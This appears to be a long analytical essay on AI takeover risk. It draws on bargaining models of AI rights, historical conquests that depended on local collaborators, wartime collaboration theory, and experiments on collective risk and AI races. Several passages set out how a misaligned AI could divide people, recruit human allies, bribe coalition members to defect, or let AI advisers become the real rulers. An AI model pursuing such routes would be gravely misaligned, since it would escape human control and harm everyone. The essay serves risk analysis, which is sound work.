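Salib and Goldstein propose instead that AIs should be able to make contracts, own property and sue for harm, as companies can. An AI could then design a vaccine in return for computing time, and a court could enforce the deal. In their model, each trade gives each side a payoff of 3. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, which is more than it could have got from a surprise attack. Peace then becomes a stable outcome, but war is stable too, because a side that expects an attack still does better by attacking.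 They therefore want to grant the rights early, to signal that people intend to cooperate.

The calculation leaves out impatience. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more trades. But if each trade counted for 0.1% less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3 ÷ 0.001 = 3,000. No number of trades would then outweigh an attack unless each trade became more valuable.

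People also need something to sell. Salib and Goldstein argue that they might have it even if AIs were better at every task. An AI that was short of chips could save them for its most valuable work and pay people to maintain its servers, since people don't need those chips to live. If energy were scarce instead, the AI would have a reason to take it and let people starve. Salib and Goldstein accept that their proposal wouldn't restrain an AI so powerful that it had little to gain from trade and little to fear from war.

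Mohseni replies that human work has to be worth more to the AI than the resources people need. If people need a fifth of all resources and their help adds only a tenth to what the AI can produce, trade won't keep them as well off as before. Institutions might still protect them by ensuring that an AI would lose something it values if it attacked. Salib and Goldstein suggest, for example, a system that would cripple the production of advanced chips if AIs tried to take over. But this would work only while the threatened loss was large compared with what the AI stood to gain.

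### When "humans" are several players

Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that they treat many people as a single player. Their account of how a conflict would start shows why this matters. Like the developers in Carlsmith's report, a company that replaces a misaligned system puts everyone at risk for its own benefit, because the system may fight back. Suppose the replacement is worth 50 to the company but carries a 10% chance of a conflict in which humanity would lose 1,000, including 10 lost by the company. The expected loss is 100 for humanity but only 1 for the company, so the company would shut the system down, whereas a single player representing all humans would leave it running or look for a safer way to replace it.

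A promise to respect AI rights is also harder to believe if many governments have to keep it. One country might honour its contracts with AIs while another seizes their property. AIs could move their business to the more reliable country, which would give governments a reason to keep their word. But countries competing for this business might also offer AIs ever better terms, as the chip-making countries do in Mohseni's example. The gains from trade could then go mainly to AIs and to the few people who own what AIs need.

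Division also changes the commitment problem. In the two-round example, people attack because they have a 90% chance of winning. If that chance requires every major state to join in, and a state acting with a few allies would have only a 45% chance, the allies together can expect only 0.72 from war, so they would accept a far worse deal than a united humanity would. Human division may therefore make an early war against AI less likely, but it would do so by leaving people too weak to start one.

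In Mohseni's model of the transition, "humans" can likewise halt the transition if they expect to lose from it. If there are several countries, an AI or its owner could offer one of them a private reward for refusing to stop. Mohseni also finds that misaligned AIs spread unless they expect penalties at least as large as the share of resources that aligned AIs leave to people. If aligned AIs leave people 20%, inspectors who catch half of the misaligned AIs and take half of their resources impose an expected penalty of 25%, which is enough. Misaligned AIs could still grow in a country without inspections.

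A government may also fear another government's growing power. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* argues that commitment problems create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops superintelligence. A state that expects a rival to dominate it may want to strike while it still can. The same reasoning leads people to attack AIs in Goldstein's model, but here it gives people a reason to attack each other, even if no AI is misaligned.

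Goldstein leaves out rivalry between interest groups within a state, partly because nobody can predict what particular leaders or groups will want. He does consider how to divide the AIs. Developers could build systems that think in very different ways, and states could give AIs some rights so that they identify with their own country rather than with other AIs. He uses an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which twenty people fail to overpower one man with a gun and six bullets because they can't coordinate. Goldstein compares the AIs to the twenty people, but the example applies equally well to a divided humanity.

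Salib and Goldstein expect that if AIs tried to seize power and failed, people would probably unite around the view that sharing the world with AIs was no longer safe. This is a prediction about how people behave when they face a common enemy that can also offer some of them a deal. Their game doesn't imply it, because the game starts with people already united.

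## Conquests and occupations that relied on local allies

The bargaining models imply that a newcomer can gain a lot when the people it faces are divided. Many conquerors and occupying powers depended on such divisions because they had far fewer soldiers and officials than the societies they ruled.

### Mexico and Peru

In April 1519, Hernán Cortés landed in Yucatán with about 500 men, 13 horses and a few cannons. He wanted to conquer the Aztec empire, which had several million people, more than 200,000 of them in its capital, Tenochtitlan. Cortés took the emperor hostage in his own palace, but in 1520 the city rose against the Spaniards, who escaped with heavy losses (Kokotajlo, 2020, *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover*). In May 1521 he attacked again with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 native warriors, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztecs. By Kokotajlo's figures,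 Spaniards made up about 0.5% to 1.2% of the army that took the city.

The Spanish records are also biased. According to *Behind-the-Scenes of the Spanish Conquest*, conquistadors deliberately understated the native forces in reports on their own services. The people of Tlaxcala, the most important of the allies, answered with a pictorial history in which native warriors save the injured Cortés during the siege.

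Tlaxcala was a city-state that had stayed independent of the Aztec empire for decades. Its warriors fought the Spaniards in September 1519 before joining them. The archaeologist David Carballo argues in Oxford University Press' *Native conquistadors* (2021) that the conquest would have been impossible without native allies, who saw a chance to overturn the existing order. The Tlaxcalans supplied tens of thousands of experienced warriors, food, a refuge and knowledge of how their neighbours fought. Carballo explains that a victorious Mesoamerican city usually taxed the cities it defeated but left their politics and religion alone, so the Tlaxcalans had little reason to expect that Spain would want direct control.

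Restall's *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* likewise rejects the story that a few Spaniards quickly brought down great empires. According to Publishers Weekly's review of the book, he sees the conquest as in many respects a civil war between native peoples.

Francisco Pizarro had even fewer men, just 168, when he entered Inca territory in 1532. The empire was suffering from a plague, and its emperor, Atahualpa, had just defeated his brother in a civil war. Pizarro promised to come in peace, but he ambushed Atahualpa's retinue, took the emperor hostage and spent months giving orders through him. After killing Atahualpa, Pizarro allied with some of the Inca generals to take the capital, Cuzco, and the Spaniards then ruled through a puppet emperor, Manco Inca. Manco escaped and led a rebellion that wiped out four columns of Spanish reinforcements, but he couldn't retake Cuzco, and his followers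 lost heart. Kokotajlo acknowledges in his post that Spain did not fully control the region until 1572.

### What Kokotajlo concludes from the conquistadors

Kokotajlo argued that an AI starting with few resources would not necessarily need godlike powers, contrary to a view he had often heard that it would have to become stronger than the rest of the world combined. His third example is the Portuguese commander Afonso de Albuquerque, who had seized strategic ports around the Indian Ocean by 1513, usually with about a thousand European soldiers and the help of local allies. In several battles his enemies had more cannons than he did. Kokotajlo thinks the three conquerors had somewhat better technology than their opponents and more experience with unfamiliar societies.

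In a talk later that year, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, Kokotajlo describes a military takeover as "a diplomatic process in which you convince people to obey you". The newcomer wins a battle, gains allies and uses them in the next one. People join partly because they expect others to join, so the newcomer only has to look like a better side to join than its rivals. In the AI version in Kokotajlo's post, people with AI advisers fight a war against people without them and win, but by the end the advisers have become the real rulers.

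Some readers, including Matthew Barnett, objected that disease was responsible for much of the conquerors' success. Smallpox spread through Mexico before the final siege and killed people on all sides. Kokotajlo first accepted that his conclusion might apply only in times of chaos, but withdrew that concession after reading three history books. Albuquerque succeeded without an epidemic.

A plague can help invaders by destroying an empire's ability to coordinate, as well as by killing its people. If an empire has 10,000 times as many people as the invading force and a plague kills nine in ten, the survivors still outnumber the invaders 1,000 to one. But they may have lost their commanders, their harvest and their confidence in the government, and so be unable to use their numbers. A war or a pandemic could help an AI in the same way, whether or not the AI had caused it.

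The cases may also be unrepresentative. When someone at the talk asked about failed conquistadors, Kokotajlo guessed that half a dozen to a dozen parties had wandered around the Americas, found little and died of starvation or something similar. Those parties had no empire to conquer, so their deaths are weak evidence of how often the strategy fails. But Cortés and Pizarro nearly died the same way, and their successes were not independent, because Pizarro could copy Cortés.

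Another participant asked why nobody had ever conquered the whole world if each conquest makes the next one easier. Kokotajlo answered that large empires struggle to communicate over long distances and to stay united once their enemies are weak. Someone else estimated that large premodern empires had at most about 60 million people, except for the Mongol empire, which had about 110 million and split within a generation. AI systems that could communicate instantly and copy their administrators might avoid some of these limits.

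### Do the allies weaken the comparison?

Cortés's allies are a bigger problem for Kokotajlo's argument than disease is. In the same discussion, he put the native share of Cortés's army at 98%. If that is roughly right, the siege is poor evidence that a thousand foreigners with steel and gunpowder could defeat an empire of millions. A critic could fairly say that one group of native peoples defeated another with Spanish help.

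But the critic also has to explain why Spain ended up governing Mexico, including the Tlaxcalans, who had fought on its side and had far more soldiers in the siege. One reason may be that Spain could keep sending people across the Atlantic, while no Tlaxcalan army could reach Spain. Some of the allies may also have preferred Spanish leaders to those of another local city. An AI might have the same two advantages if it could keep making copies of itself and if rival states trusted it more than they trusted each other.

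The conquerors' reliance on local allies therefore weakens the claim that a small AI could overpower the world on its own, but it supports the claim that an AI could win with human help and then stop needing it, as in Karnofsky's scenario. Winning this way would require people who distrust each other more than they distrust the AI, as the Tlaxcalans distrusted Tenochtitlan more than they distrusted the Spanish.

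### Ruling through local people

The British conquest of India also depended on local divisions. At Plassey in 1757, Robert Clive of the East India Company had about 3,000 soldiers, two-thirds of them Indian, against roughly 50,000 under the ruler of Bengal. Clive had secretly won over one of the ruler's commanders, Mir Jafar, whose troops stayed out of the fighting. A century later the Company had well over 200,000 Indian soldiers and about 40,000 European ones. Around 1900, the roughly 1,000 members of the Indian Civil Service, nearly all of them British, headed a government for almost 300 million people, and Indians did most of the work below them.

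Colonial Africa had even fewer European officials relative to its population. Richens (2009), in *The Economic Legacies of the ‘Thin White Line’*, counts barely 3,000 European administrators for nearly 90 million Africans in the British, French and Belgian colonies of the late 1930s, or about one for every 30,000 people. The administrators had to rule through chiefs and customary law, whether or not they believed in doing so.

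In 1972 the British historian Ronald Robinson made this dependence the basis of a theory of imperialism. Earlier theories had looked for the causes of empire mainly in Europe. Robinson used collaboration to explain both how a handful of European governors could control the varied societies of Asia and Africa and how fairly small nationalist elites later persuaded them to leave. Europeans had too few people to collect taxes, keep order and settle disputes, so they needed local people who had authority or knew how the existing system worked. These collaborators had their own aims, and the terms they would accept helped shape the empire. The empire was in danger when they withdrew their help or when officials pushed them aside.

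Bührer, Eichmann and colleagues, in *Cooperation and Empire*, accept much of this but think Robinson's account focuses too much on elites and separates colonisers from colonised too neatly. They also warn that "collaboration" suggests treason against nations that often didn't exist yet. In Hyderabad, in southern India, the first British representatives had to follow local forms of diplomacy. The ruler cooperated with them on condition that they supplied troops he could use against his Indian rivals.

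Other historians put more weight on force. According to the London Review of Books' review of *The Oxford History of the British Empire. Vol. I*, D. A. Washbrook describes how the army in nineteenth-century India spread its garrisons across the country, treated the slightest disorder as the start of a revolt, and even sent soldiers to attend the collection of taxes. The South African writer Ruth First argues that some groups in Africa joined the invaders out of self-interest, but that the colonial powers still owed their position to force. These accounts are compatible with Robinson's, since a government can use local soldiers to coerce everybody else. Bührer and colleagues note that colonial states usually turned to violence when cooperation failed.

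Indirect rule could also create new divisions. Richens argues that it increased competition among Africans for land and power, because people had a stronger claim if they could show that custom supported it. In 1930 an official in what is now Ghana reported that any disturbances were invariably "faction fights". People fighting over a chieftaincy were not fighting the colonial government. An AI that chose which companies or ministries to help could unintentionally have a similar effect, because they would have reason to compete for its help.

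### Why people collaborate in wartime

The political scientist Stathis Kalyvas has studied why people help one armed group rather than another. *Fearon–Kalyvas Model* (Kikuta, Inata and Maekawa, 2025) calls his work and Fearon's arguably the most influential in conflict studies in recent decades.

In *The Logic of Violence in Civil War*, Kalyvas separates what people prefer from what they do. A Vietnamese farmer might attend a communist rally at midnight and vote in a government election the next morning, and both sides would count him as a supporter. Kalyvas proposes that the more control an armed group has over an area, the more its people will collaborate with the group. Suppose a village prefers the rebels and helps them while they hold it. If the army drives the rebels out, the villagers start helping the army, even though their preferences haven't changed. If the army stays for years,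 their preferences may change too.

The theory helps explain why occupiers have found recruits so easily. Kalyvas cites an estimate that more than a million Soviet citizens fought on the German side in the Second World War, and that collaborators outnumbered partisans by about two to one. In Angola in 1974, Portugal had 61,816 locally recruited troops, while the independence movements had at most 22,000 fighters. Throughout the Algerian war of 1954–62, more Algerians fought for France than in the main rebel army.

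These numbers don't show that most recruits wanted foreign rule. Kalyvas finds that people join armed groups for pay, status, protection, revenge or because relatives have joined, and usually for several of these reasons at once. Ideology seems to matter less to members of pro-government militias than to rebels. According to an estimate in an essay from JCFA, a research institute in Jerusalem, no more than 2% of Europeans supported unconditional collaboration with Nazi Germany, but Germany still got a great deal of practical help.

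When Germany occupied France, it left a French government in place at Vichy and relied heavily on French officials and police. In July 1942, thousands of French policemen arrested about 13,000 Jews in and around Paris for Germany to deport. Many French people also disliked armed resistance. Kalyvas cites a study of private letters that the authorities around Montpellier opened in December 1943. Of the 4,352 letters that mentioned acts the government listed as terrorism, 3,976 were hostile to the resistance and only 142 were sympathetic. Some writers may have guessed that officials would read their letters, but the difference is very large.

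Kocher, Lawrence and Monteiro (2018), in *Nationalism, Collaboration, and Resistance*, argue that domestic political competition and the international situation kept French nationalism from producing wholesale resistance to the German occupation. So even people who share a language, a state and a recent defeat may not agree that fighting the occupier comes first, and people who shared only their humanity would have less to unite them.

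A shared ethnic identity doesn't prevent defection. In *Ethnic Defection in Civil War*, Kalyvas (2008) criticises scholars for treating ethnic groups as single actors, when members often join organisations hostile to their own group. The best predictors of defection are who controls the territory and how much violence the rebels have used. Defection also requires someone to recruit, pay and protect the defectors. In *Between a Rock and a Hard Place*, Staniland (2012) argues from the case of Sunni fighters in Iraq that deadly competition between rebel factions can drive one of them to join the government.

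Once people have collaborated, it can be hard for them to stop. According to Kalyvas, the Guatemalan army withheld weapons from new militiamen until they had killed guerrillas and guerrillas had killed some of them, after which they could hardly change sides. Fascist collaborators in western Europe also became more closely bound to the occupiers, because their neighbours shunned them as traitors and the resistance hunted them, as Lima (2023) describes in a published interview with the historian David Alegre.

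If Kalyvas is right, an AI would need enough control over some place or institution to reward people who helped it and punish those who didn't. It wouldn't have to convince them that its rule was good. But this theory explains why collaboration grows under an established power better than it explains why the first collaborators join. An AI with no territory would first have to rely on people with grievances or private ambitions, as Cortés did in Tlaxcala.

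### When the invaders or their opponents united

Invaders don't have to be united to win. While Cortés held the Aztec emperor hostage, he had to march back to the coast and defeat a Spanish force twice the size of his own that had come to arrest him. He then took the survivors into his army. The conquerors of Peru fought a civil war among themselves before they had finished the conquest, and Albuquerque fought Portuguese traitors and defied a rival commander. Kokotajlo finds it astonishing that local rulers didn't exploit these quarrels. He suggests that the conquerors must have been "united in the ways that mattered". This is plausible but hard to test, because we identify what mattered only after we know who won.

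Rival powers have also agreed in advance on how to share their conquests. European governments met in Berlin in 1884 and 1885 to set rules for claiming territory in Africa, and over the next three decades they divided up most of the continent without fighting a major war against each other there. Britain and France came close to war over Fashoda, in Sudan, in 1898, but negotiated a settlement. This supports Kokotajlo's claim that competing AIs could exclude people from their deals. However, the Europeans had ambassadors, written treaties and centuries of practice at diplomacy, and they could watch each other. Their agreements also broke down in 1914, when the same governments went to war in Europe and then in Africa, where they recruited large numbers of Africans to fight each other.

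Divided peoples have sometimes united in time to defeat an invader. When Persia invaded Greece in 480 BC, Athens and Sparta fought together and won, although they became enemies again within a few decades. Greek unity was far from complete. The monument that commemorates the victory lists only 31 of the several hundred communities in Greece, and Thebes fought for Persia.

A strategy of dividing opponents can fail when the local ally an outsider strengthens becomes its most dangerous opponent, as happened to Italy at Adwa in 1896. The Italians had earlier armed Menelik, a regional ruler in Ethiopia, to weaken the emperor. Menelik then became emperor himself and united the regional lords against Italy, including some who had dealt with the Italians. His army of about 100,000 men defeated an Italian army of fewer than 20,000.

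Indian soldiers came close to destroying the East India Company's rule in 1857. Hindu and Muslim soldiers of its Bengal Army rebelled together and took Delhi, but most soldiers in its other two armies did not join them, and troops from Punjab helped the British retake the city.

These cases suggest that a coalition can resist an invader without complete unity, but it must be strong enough and form before the invader is secure. The Greeks could see that a Persian army was invading, and Menelik knew that Italy claimed his country. A coalition against an AI would be harder to form if people couldn't agree on whether the AI was trying to take over.

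### What happened to the collaborators

Some collaborators did quite well. Tlaxcala kept a favoured status under Spanish rule, and for the rest of the sixteenth century its people negotiated for partial self-government as a recognised "Indian Republic". They also fought in Spain's later conquests, from Central America to what is now the southwestern United States. According to Carballo, they strengthened their case with histories that showed Tlaxcala as loyal from the beginning and left out their first battles against the Spaniards. A map by their Otomi neighbours shows horsemen beheading native people in the same encounter. Kokotajlo originally wrote that the Spaniards had broken their treaties with their allies, but later added that he wasn't sure this was true.

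Other local allies lost their positions once the stronger party had a better option. Mir Jafar became ruler of Bengal after Plassey, but the East India Company replaced him with his son-in-law in 1760, then reinstated him in 1763 when the son-in-law resisted. During the First World War, Arab leaders rebelled against the Ottoman Empire with British support, then learned that the Allies planned to divide Ottoman territory among themselves.

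Collaborators may also suffer if their patron loses or leaves. Cliffipedia's *Wartime collaboration* notes that independent Algeria regards the *harkis*, Muslim Algerians who served with the French army, as traitors. After 1945, European countries treated collaboration as a betrayal whatever its motives, according to the JCFA essay.

A few local allies understood the probable result and helped anyway. Ghulam Husain Khan, whose family had served the Mughal and Bengal governments, offered his services to the British in the 1770s. He described how the Company's corruption was draining Bengal's wealth and was convinced that the British would never learn the region's customs. Bührer and colleagues consider such decisions treacherous when the collaborators know that the newcomers will destroy the existing order rather than simply take it over. Khan's case suggests that warnings alone won't stop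 people from helping a rising power if they expect it to win regardless.

### Where the comparison breaks down

These examples are the spectacular successes that people remember from a much larger set of wars, raids and failed expeditions. Nobody has counted how often small outside forces tried to exploit local divisions and failed, so the examples show that the strategy can work but not how likely it is to.

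The conquerors also needed the labour of the people they conquered. Spaniards in Mexico and Peru relied on native people to grow food and mine silver, and British officials in India relied on Indian clerks and tax collectors. This gave local people some influence even after defeat. In Africa, as Richens notes, officials who ruled through custom had to respect it, which frustrated their attempts to let individuals buy and sell land. In Mohseni's terms, the colonisers had low independence. An AI would start with low independence too, but if it could run robots and copy itself, it could eventually fill both the 3,000 administrators' posts and the chiefs' posts.

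Resistance was possible partly because the rulers knew so little about where their opponents were. In Vietnam, the insurgents hid among civilians. Kalyvas cites a CIA estimate that fewer than 1% of nearly two million small American-led and allied operations there from 1966 to 1968 made contact with them. An AI that could read most messages and track most phones might find its opponents much more easily.

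Conquered peoples could also learn from their conquerors. They acquired guns and horses, studied European law and built nationalist movements that eventually forced the colonial powers out. Humans may be unable to learn what a superintelligence knows, a handicap Kokotajlo gave his imaginary Atlanteans. Nationalists could make colonial rule expensive by striking, refusing to pay taxes or leaving government service. Humans could put similar pressure on an AI only while it still needed their work.

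## Experiments on how people cooperate against a shared threat

The Greeks who fought Persia could see an army coming, but people facing a misaligned AI might disagree about whether it was dangerous. Wars differ in too many ways to show how much such a disagreement matters. In a laboratory, researchers can expose many groups to the same danger and change only its size or what the members know about it.

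### The collective-risk game

The biologist Manfred Milinski and colleagues published the standard experiment, which simulates climate negotiations, in 2008. They put students into groups of six and gave each student €40. In each of ten rounds, the players anonymously paid €0, €2 or €4 into a shared account. If the account held at least €120 at the end, everyone kept whatever they had left. If it held less, they lost their remaining money with a probability they knew from the start. A fair share was €2 a round, or €20 in total.

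| Chance of loss if the group fails | Each player keeps if all pay a fair share | Each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Groups at 10% did better by keeping their money, so their failures aren't evidence of poor cooperation. The result at 90% is more worrying, because half the groups fell short even though players who paid a fair share could expect to keep five times as much as players in a group that paid nothing. Groups at 90% collected about €118 on average, so those that failed mostly came close, and lost because each player hoped somebody else would make up the difference.

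The players agreed on the odds, whereas people disagree widely about the chance of an AI takeover, and those who think it is small have less reason to give anything up. But a 10% chance of dying is much harder to accept than a 10% chance of losing a few euros.

Groups cooperate better when their members can communicate. Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, describe a version of the game in which software controlled the first three rounds, forcing three players to pay the maximum and three to pay nothing. The players left richer by this then kept paying much less than the others. Groups were far more likely to succeed when players could make non-binding announcements of how much they intended to pay, because the rich could signal that they would make up for what the poor had already spent. In another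 experiment, reported in *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks*, messages had no effect on committed free riders but helped cooperative players keep going when their group had fallen behind, so a coalition may not need to win over everyone.

### Not knowing where the danger begins

Milinski's players also knew exactly how much their group had to contribute. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested what happens when players don't know this. They put 400 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 and ten more at €1, and every chip bought paid each group member €0.05. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15. Before buying, the students each proposed a group target and pledged a contribution, but the pledges weren't binding.

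When the students knew that the group needed 150 chips, 8 of 10 groups succeeded. When they knew the target but not the size of the loss, which could be anything from €10 to €20, all 10 succeeded. But when the target could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, all 20 groups failed, whether or not the students knew how large the loss would be. Of those groups, 16 bought so few chips that failure was certain.

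The incentives explain the difference. If the target is 150 and the other nine players buy 15 chips each, the tenth can spend €6 on 15 chips and save herself €15, so buying them is in her interest. If the target is unknown and the group has bought 120 chips, one more chip lowers the chance of disaster by one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to each player, and pays each of them another €0.05. The chip is worth €2 to the group in total, but the player who buys it spends €1 and gets back only €0.20.

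When the students knew the target, 98% bought at least as many chips as they had pledged. When they didn't know it, they proposed higher targets for the group, but about four in five then bought fewer chips than they had pledged. These groups readily agreed that there was a danger and that they should do more about it, yet they bought about 78 chips on average, roughly half as many as groups that knew the target.

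In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg then found that cooperation can survive very little uncertainty. According to Hurlstone and colleagues' summary, 40% of groups succeeded when the target could lie anywhere between 145 and 155 chips, and none did when the range was 140 to 160.

These games had a single round of buying, so players couldn't learn anything during the game. Hurlstone and colleagues ran a ten-round game with 240 people in groups of six, and gave some groups a surprise warning halfway through. They compared the groups by whether each had paid in at least $120, the known target in one condition and the average of the possible targets in the others.

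| What the players knew about the target | Groups that paid in at least $120 |
|---|---|
| Exactly $120 | 90% |
| Between $0 and $240 | 30% |
| The same, then a warning that it was between $84 and $156 | 40% |
| The same, then a warning that it was between $108 and $132 | 70% |

The vague warning had little effect, but the precise one clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. The success rate also rose from 30% to 70%, though with only ten groups in each condition, that rise could be due to chance. Even after the precise warning, only 20% of groups paid the $132 needed to guarantee their safety.

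AI is closer to the games with an unknown target, because nobody knows how capable a misaligned system would have to be before people could no longer stop it. A company deciding whether to train a slightly stronger model is in much the same position as the student with the €1 chip, and it can tell itself that this model probably won't be the one that is too capable to stop.

The warning shots that Carlsmith discusses would resemble the mid-game warnings. Hurlstone's results suggest that an incident would help only if people could learn from it fairly exactly how close they were to the danger, and few incidents would make that clear. The players also had no reason to doubt the experimenter, while a real warning would come from scientists, companies or governments that people might not trust.

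Barrett and Dannenberg's more encouraging result, that doubt about the size of the loss doesn't reduce cooperation, probably doesn't carry over to AI. The students in their experiment knew they would lose at least €10. Many people doubt that advanced AI will cause any loss, and some expect to gain a great deal from it.

### Rival groups and common enemies

The psychologist Muzafer Sherif contributed much to the idea that a common enemy unites people. In 1954, his team took 22 boys aged about 11 to a summer camp at Robbers Cave, in Oklahoma. The boys were split into two groups that at first didn't know about each other, and the groups named themselves the Rattlers and the Eagles. Once the staff set the groups against each other in a tournament with prizes, the boys burned flags, raided cabins and fought. Shared meals and film shows didn't calm them.

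The staff then arranged problems that neither group could solve alone, such as a blocked water supply and a truck that wouldn't start. Hostility faded over several days. The share of the boys' named friends who came from the other group rose from 6% to 36% among the Rattlers and from 8% to 23% among the Eagles.

The experiment is weak evidence about humanity because it had only two groups, and the boys all came from similar white, Protestant, middle-class families. Gina Perry's *The Lost Boys* (2018) describes an earlier camp, in 1953, that Sherif abandoned. Those boys had made friends before the staff divided them, and they stayed friendly although the staff tried to provoke them. They came to suspect that the adults were behind the trouble. They were able to unite against an outside party because they already trusted one another and worked out who was manipulating them.

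The groups at Robbers Cave also mostly faced obstacles, such as a broken truck, rather than an enemy that could offer one group a private deal. Sherif had tried a common enemy at his first camp, in 1949, by picking a joint team to play softball against boys from elsewhere. The game brought the groups together for a while, but he thought it a poor remedy because it replaced a small conflict with a larger one.

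Most later experiments on group conflict set groups against each other, without an outside enemy that both face. In Bornstein and Ben-Yossef (1994), people could contribute money to their own group of three. Those whose group was competing against another contributed about twice as often as those whose group was not, although the personal cost was the same. Balliet, Wu and De Dreu (2014) combined 212 results on cooperation and found that people favour members of their own group by a small to medium amount (*d* = 0.32, or about a third of a standard deviation). The paper attributes this more to liking for insiders than to hostility towards outsiders.

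These findings apply more directly to rivalry between countries than to human unity against AI, though they are sometimes taken as a reason to expect such unity. If Americans see China as the rival group, they may cooperate better with other Americans, including by building AI faster. AI could unite humanity in the same way only if people saw it as a rival more strongly than they saw each other as rivals.

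### Whether robots make people feel closer

Some psychologists have tested whether people see machines this way. *Could a Rising Robot Workforce Make Humans Less Prejudiced?* (Jackson, Castelo and Gray, 2020) reports six studies with 3,312 people in total. In one, 323 people read an article that described robots either as taking over human jobs or as a passing fad. From a list of four kinds of people, those who read that robots were taking over jobs named an average of 0.38 they wouldn't want as neighbours, compared with 0.59 for the other group. In other studies, reminders of robots made people more willing to accept outsiders as leaders or relatives, and made white participants share pay more equally with minorities in an economic game. The last two studies suggest that this happened because people felt closer to humanity as a whole.

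The differences in the article experiment were small (*d* of about 0.2), and two of the three were barely statistically significant. The experiment also had no neutral condition, so the article calling robots a fad might have made people less tolerant.

In eight studies reported in *Perceived Robot Threat Reduces Prosocial Tendencies*, Xu, Zhang and Yu (2024) found that people who felt threatened by robots were more anxious about humanity's future and less willing to help others, particularly outsiders. They argue that a common danger unites people only if they think there are enough resources to deal with it and that everyone will suffer equally. Robots that take some people's jobs and enrich others meet neither condition.

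IFOW's *Could a rising robot workforce make humans less prejudiced?*, a summary of Jackson's work, offers a way to reconcile the two. Countries that automate fastest show more prejudice. When jobs disappear slowly and without an obvious cause, people blame the competitors they can see, but when a robot visibly replaces a person, workers of every background may feel they are on the same side. This is plausible, but Xu's participants were also thinking about robots, so it can't be the whole explanation.

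How human the machine seems may also matter. According to PsyPost, encountering a robot that showed humanlike emotions led people to see other humans as less human, while a clearly superhuman robot had the reverse effect. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2025) reports six experiments in which people denied robots humanlike abilities out of a preference for their own species. But someone can look down on robots without trusting foreigners any more than before. All these studies measure attitudes or small acts of generosity towards other people, and none includes a machine that can make people offers.

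### AI races between human players

Another kind of experiment has people compete to build AI. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, paired 340 people online as rival technology companies. In each round, each player chose Safe development, which moved them one step forward, or Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and earned more. The race lasted at least five rounds and nine on average. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players shared them. But each Unsafe choice raised the winner's risk of losing everything, up to 10%, 60% or 90% for a player who always chose Unsafe.

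Players chose Unsafe about 58% of the time. From the second round on, the average was 64% when the maximum risk was 10%, and 56% at both 60% and 90%. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that people would be more careful at 90% than at 60%, but they weren't. The higher figure at 10% is hard to interpret because the researchers added that condition later and recruited a different mix of people for it.

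The rules help explain why the risk mattered so little. In a nine-round race, two players who always choose Safe end up with 59 points each. If one of them chooses Unsafe once, that player wins the whole prize. Even in the 90% condition, that choice carries only a 10% risk of losing everything, so the player can expect about 99 points. But if both players choose Unsafe in every round for the same reason, they tie and face a 90% chance of losing everything, so each can expect about 7 points.

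Players mostly responded to each other. The odds that a player chose Unsafe were about 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so. The effect of race position is less clear than the paper's title suggests. After both players had chosen Safe, the leader was less likely to switch to Unsafe, but after a player had chosen Unsafe, being ahead was associated with slightly more Unsafe choices, if anything. Fernández Domingos and Han looked for these patterns only after their predictions had failed, and they describe them as associations rather than proven causes.

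The risk in this game also falls only on the player who takes it. If it fell on everyone, as it would with a misaligned AI, players might be more careful, or they might race harder because their own caution wouldn't protect them.

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes 43 sessions of *Intelligence Rising*, a role-playing game in which teams act as the United States, China and large technology companies. The game is less controlled than an experiment but more realistic. Teams can act in secret, and they can all lose together. They usually split into national blocs and stole each other's models. Companies stressed safety when they spoke to governments but often neglected it internally. Cooperation usually came only when a government imposed it, and even then deception was common. When one bloc was about to win, the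 other often used force to stop it. Good endings almost always required rivals to coordinate.

Most players knew a good deal about AI risk, so ignorance of the danger doesn't explain these results. But the three people who report them also helped design the game, ran the sessions and decided what happened after each move. They had written records of only 17 of the 43 sessions. Their account is best read as informed opinion about how such a race might go.

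### From students to states

A game with €40 at stake can't predict what governments would do to avoid extinction, but it can test whether a proposed explanation is sufficient. Barrett and Dannenberg's groups failed even though their members were equally rich, had the same information and could state their intentions, so the usual excuses for failed negotiations aren't needed to explain the result. States might do better than the students because they can change the rules. Barrett and Dannenberg point out that the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed out, which gave each country a reason to join once the others had.

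States also act through leaders, who answer to people at home. In *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game*, Milinski (2015) divided 18 players into six "countries" of three. In the version Milinski and colleagues published the following year, players could elect a representative to decide for their country, and they tended to choose selfish ones. The fairer representatives made up almost all of the shortfall, so everyone gained, but the selfish representatives' countries gained the most. An AI treaty might hold despite a few such leaders if enough of the others were willing to contribute more than their share.

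Secrecy would make that harder. In the collective-risk games, the computer shows everyone how much each player has paid. But a government that promises to limit AI can train a model in secret, and its partners may find out too late to respond.

The largest omission from these experiments is a threat that can pay people not to cooperate. Suppose an outsider wants a group in Milinski's 90% game to fail. If one player stops paying, the other five can still reach €120 by paying €24 each. If two stop, the other four have to pay €30 each, which leaves them €10, still more than the €4 they could expect from giving up. If a third stops, the remaining three would have to pay their whole €40, so they do better to give up. The first two need no bribe, because they keep all their money while the others pay. The third would lose only about €6 by dropping out, so an outsider could break up the coalition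 with a bribe slightly larger than that.

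## Experiments on how AI agents cooperate

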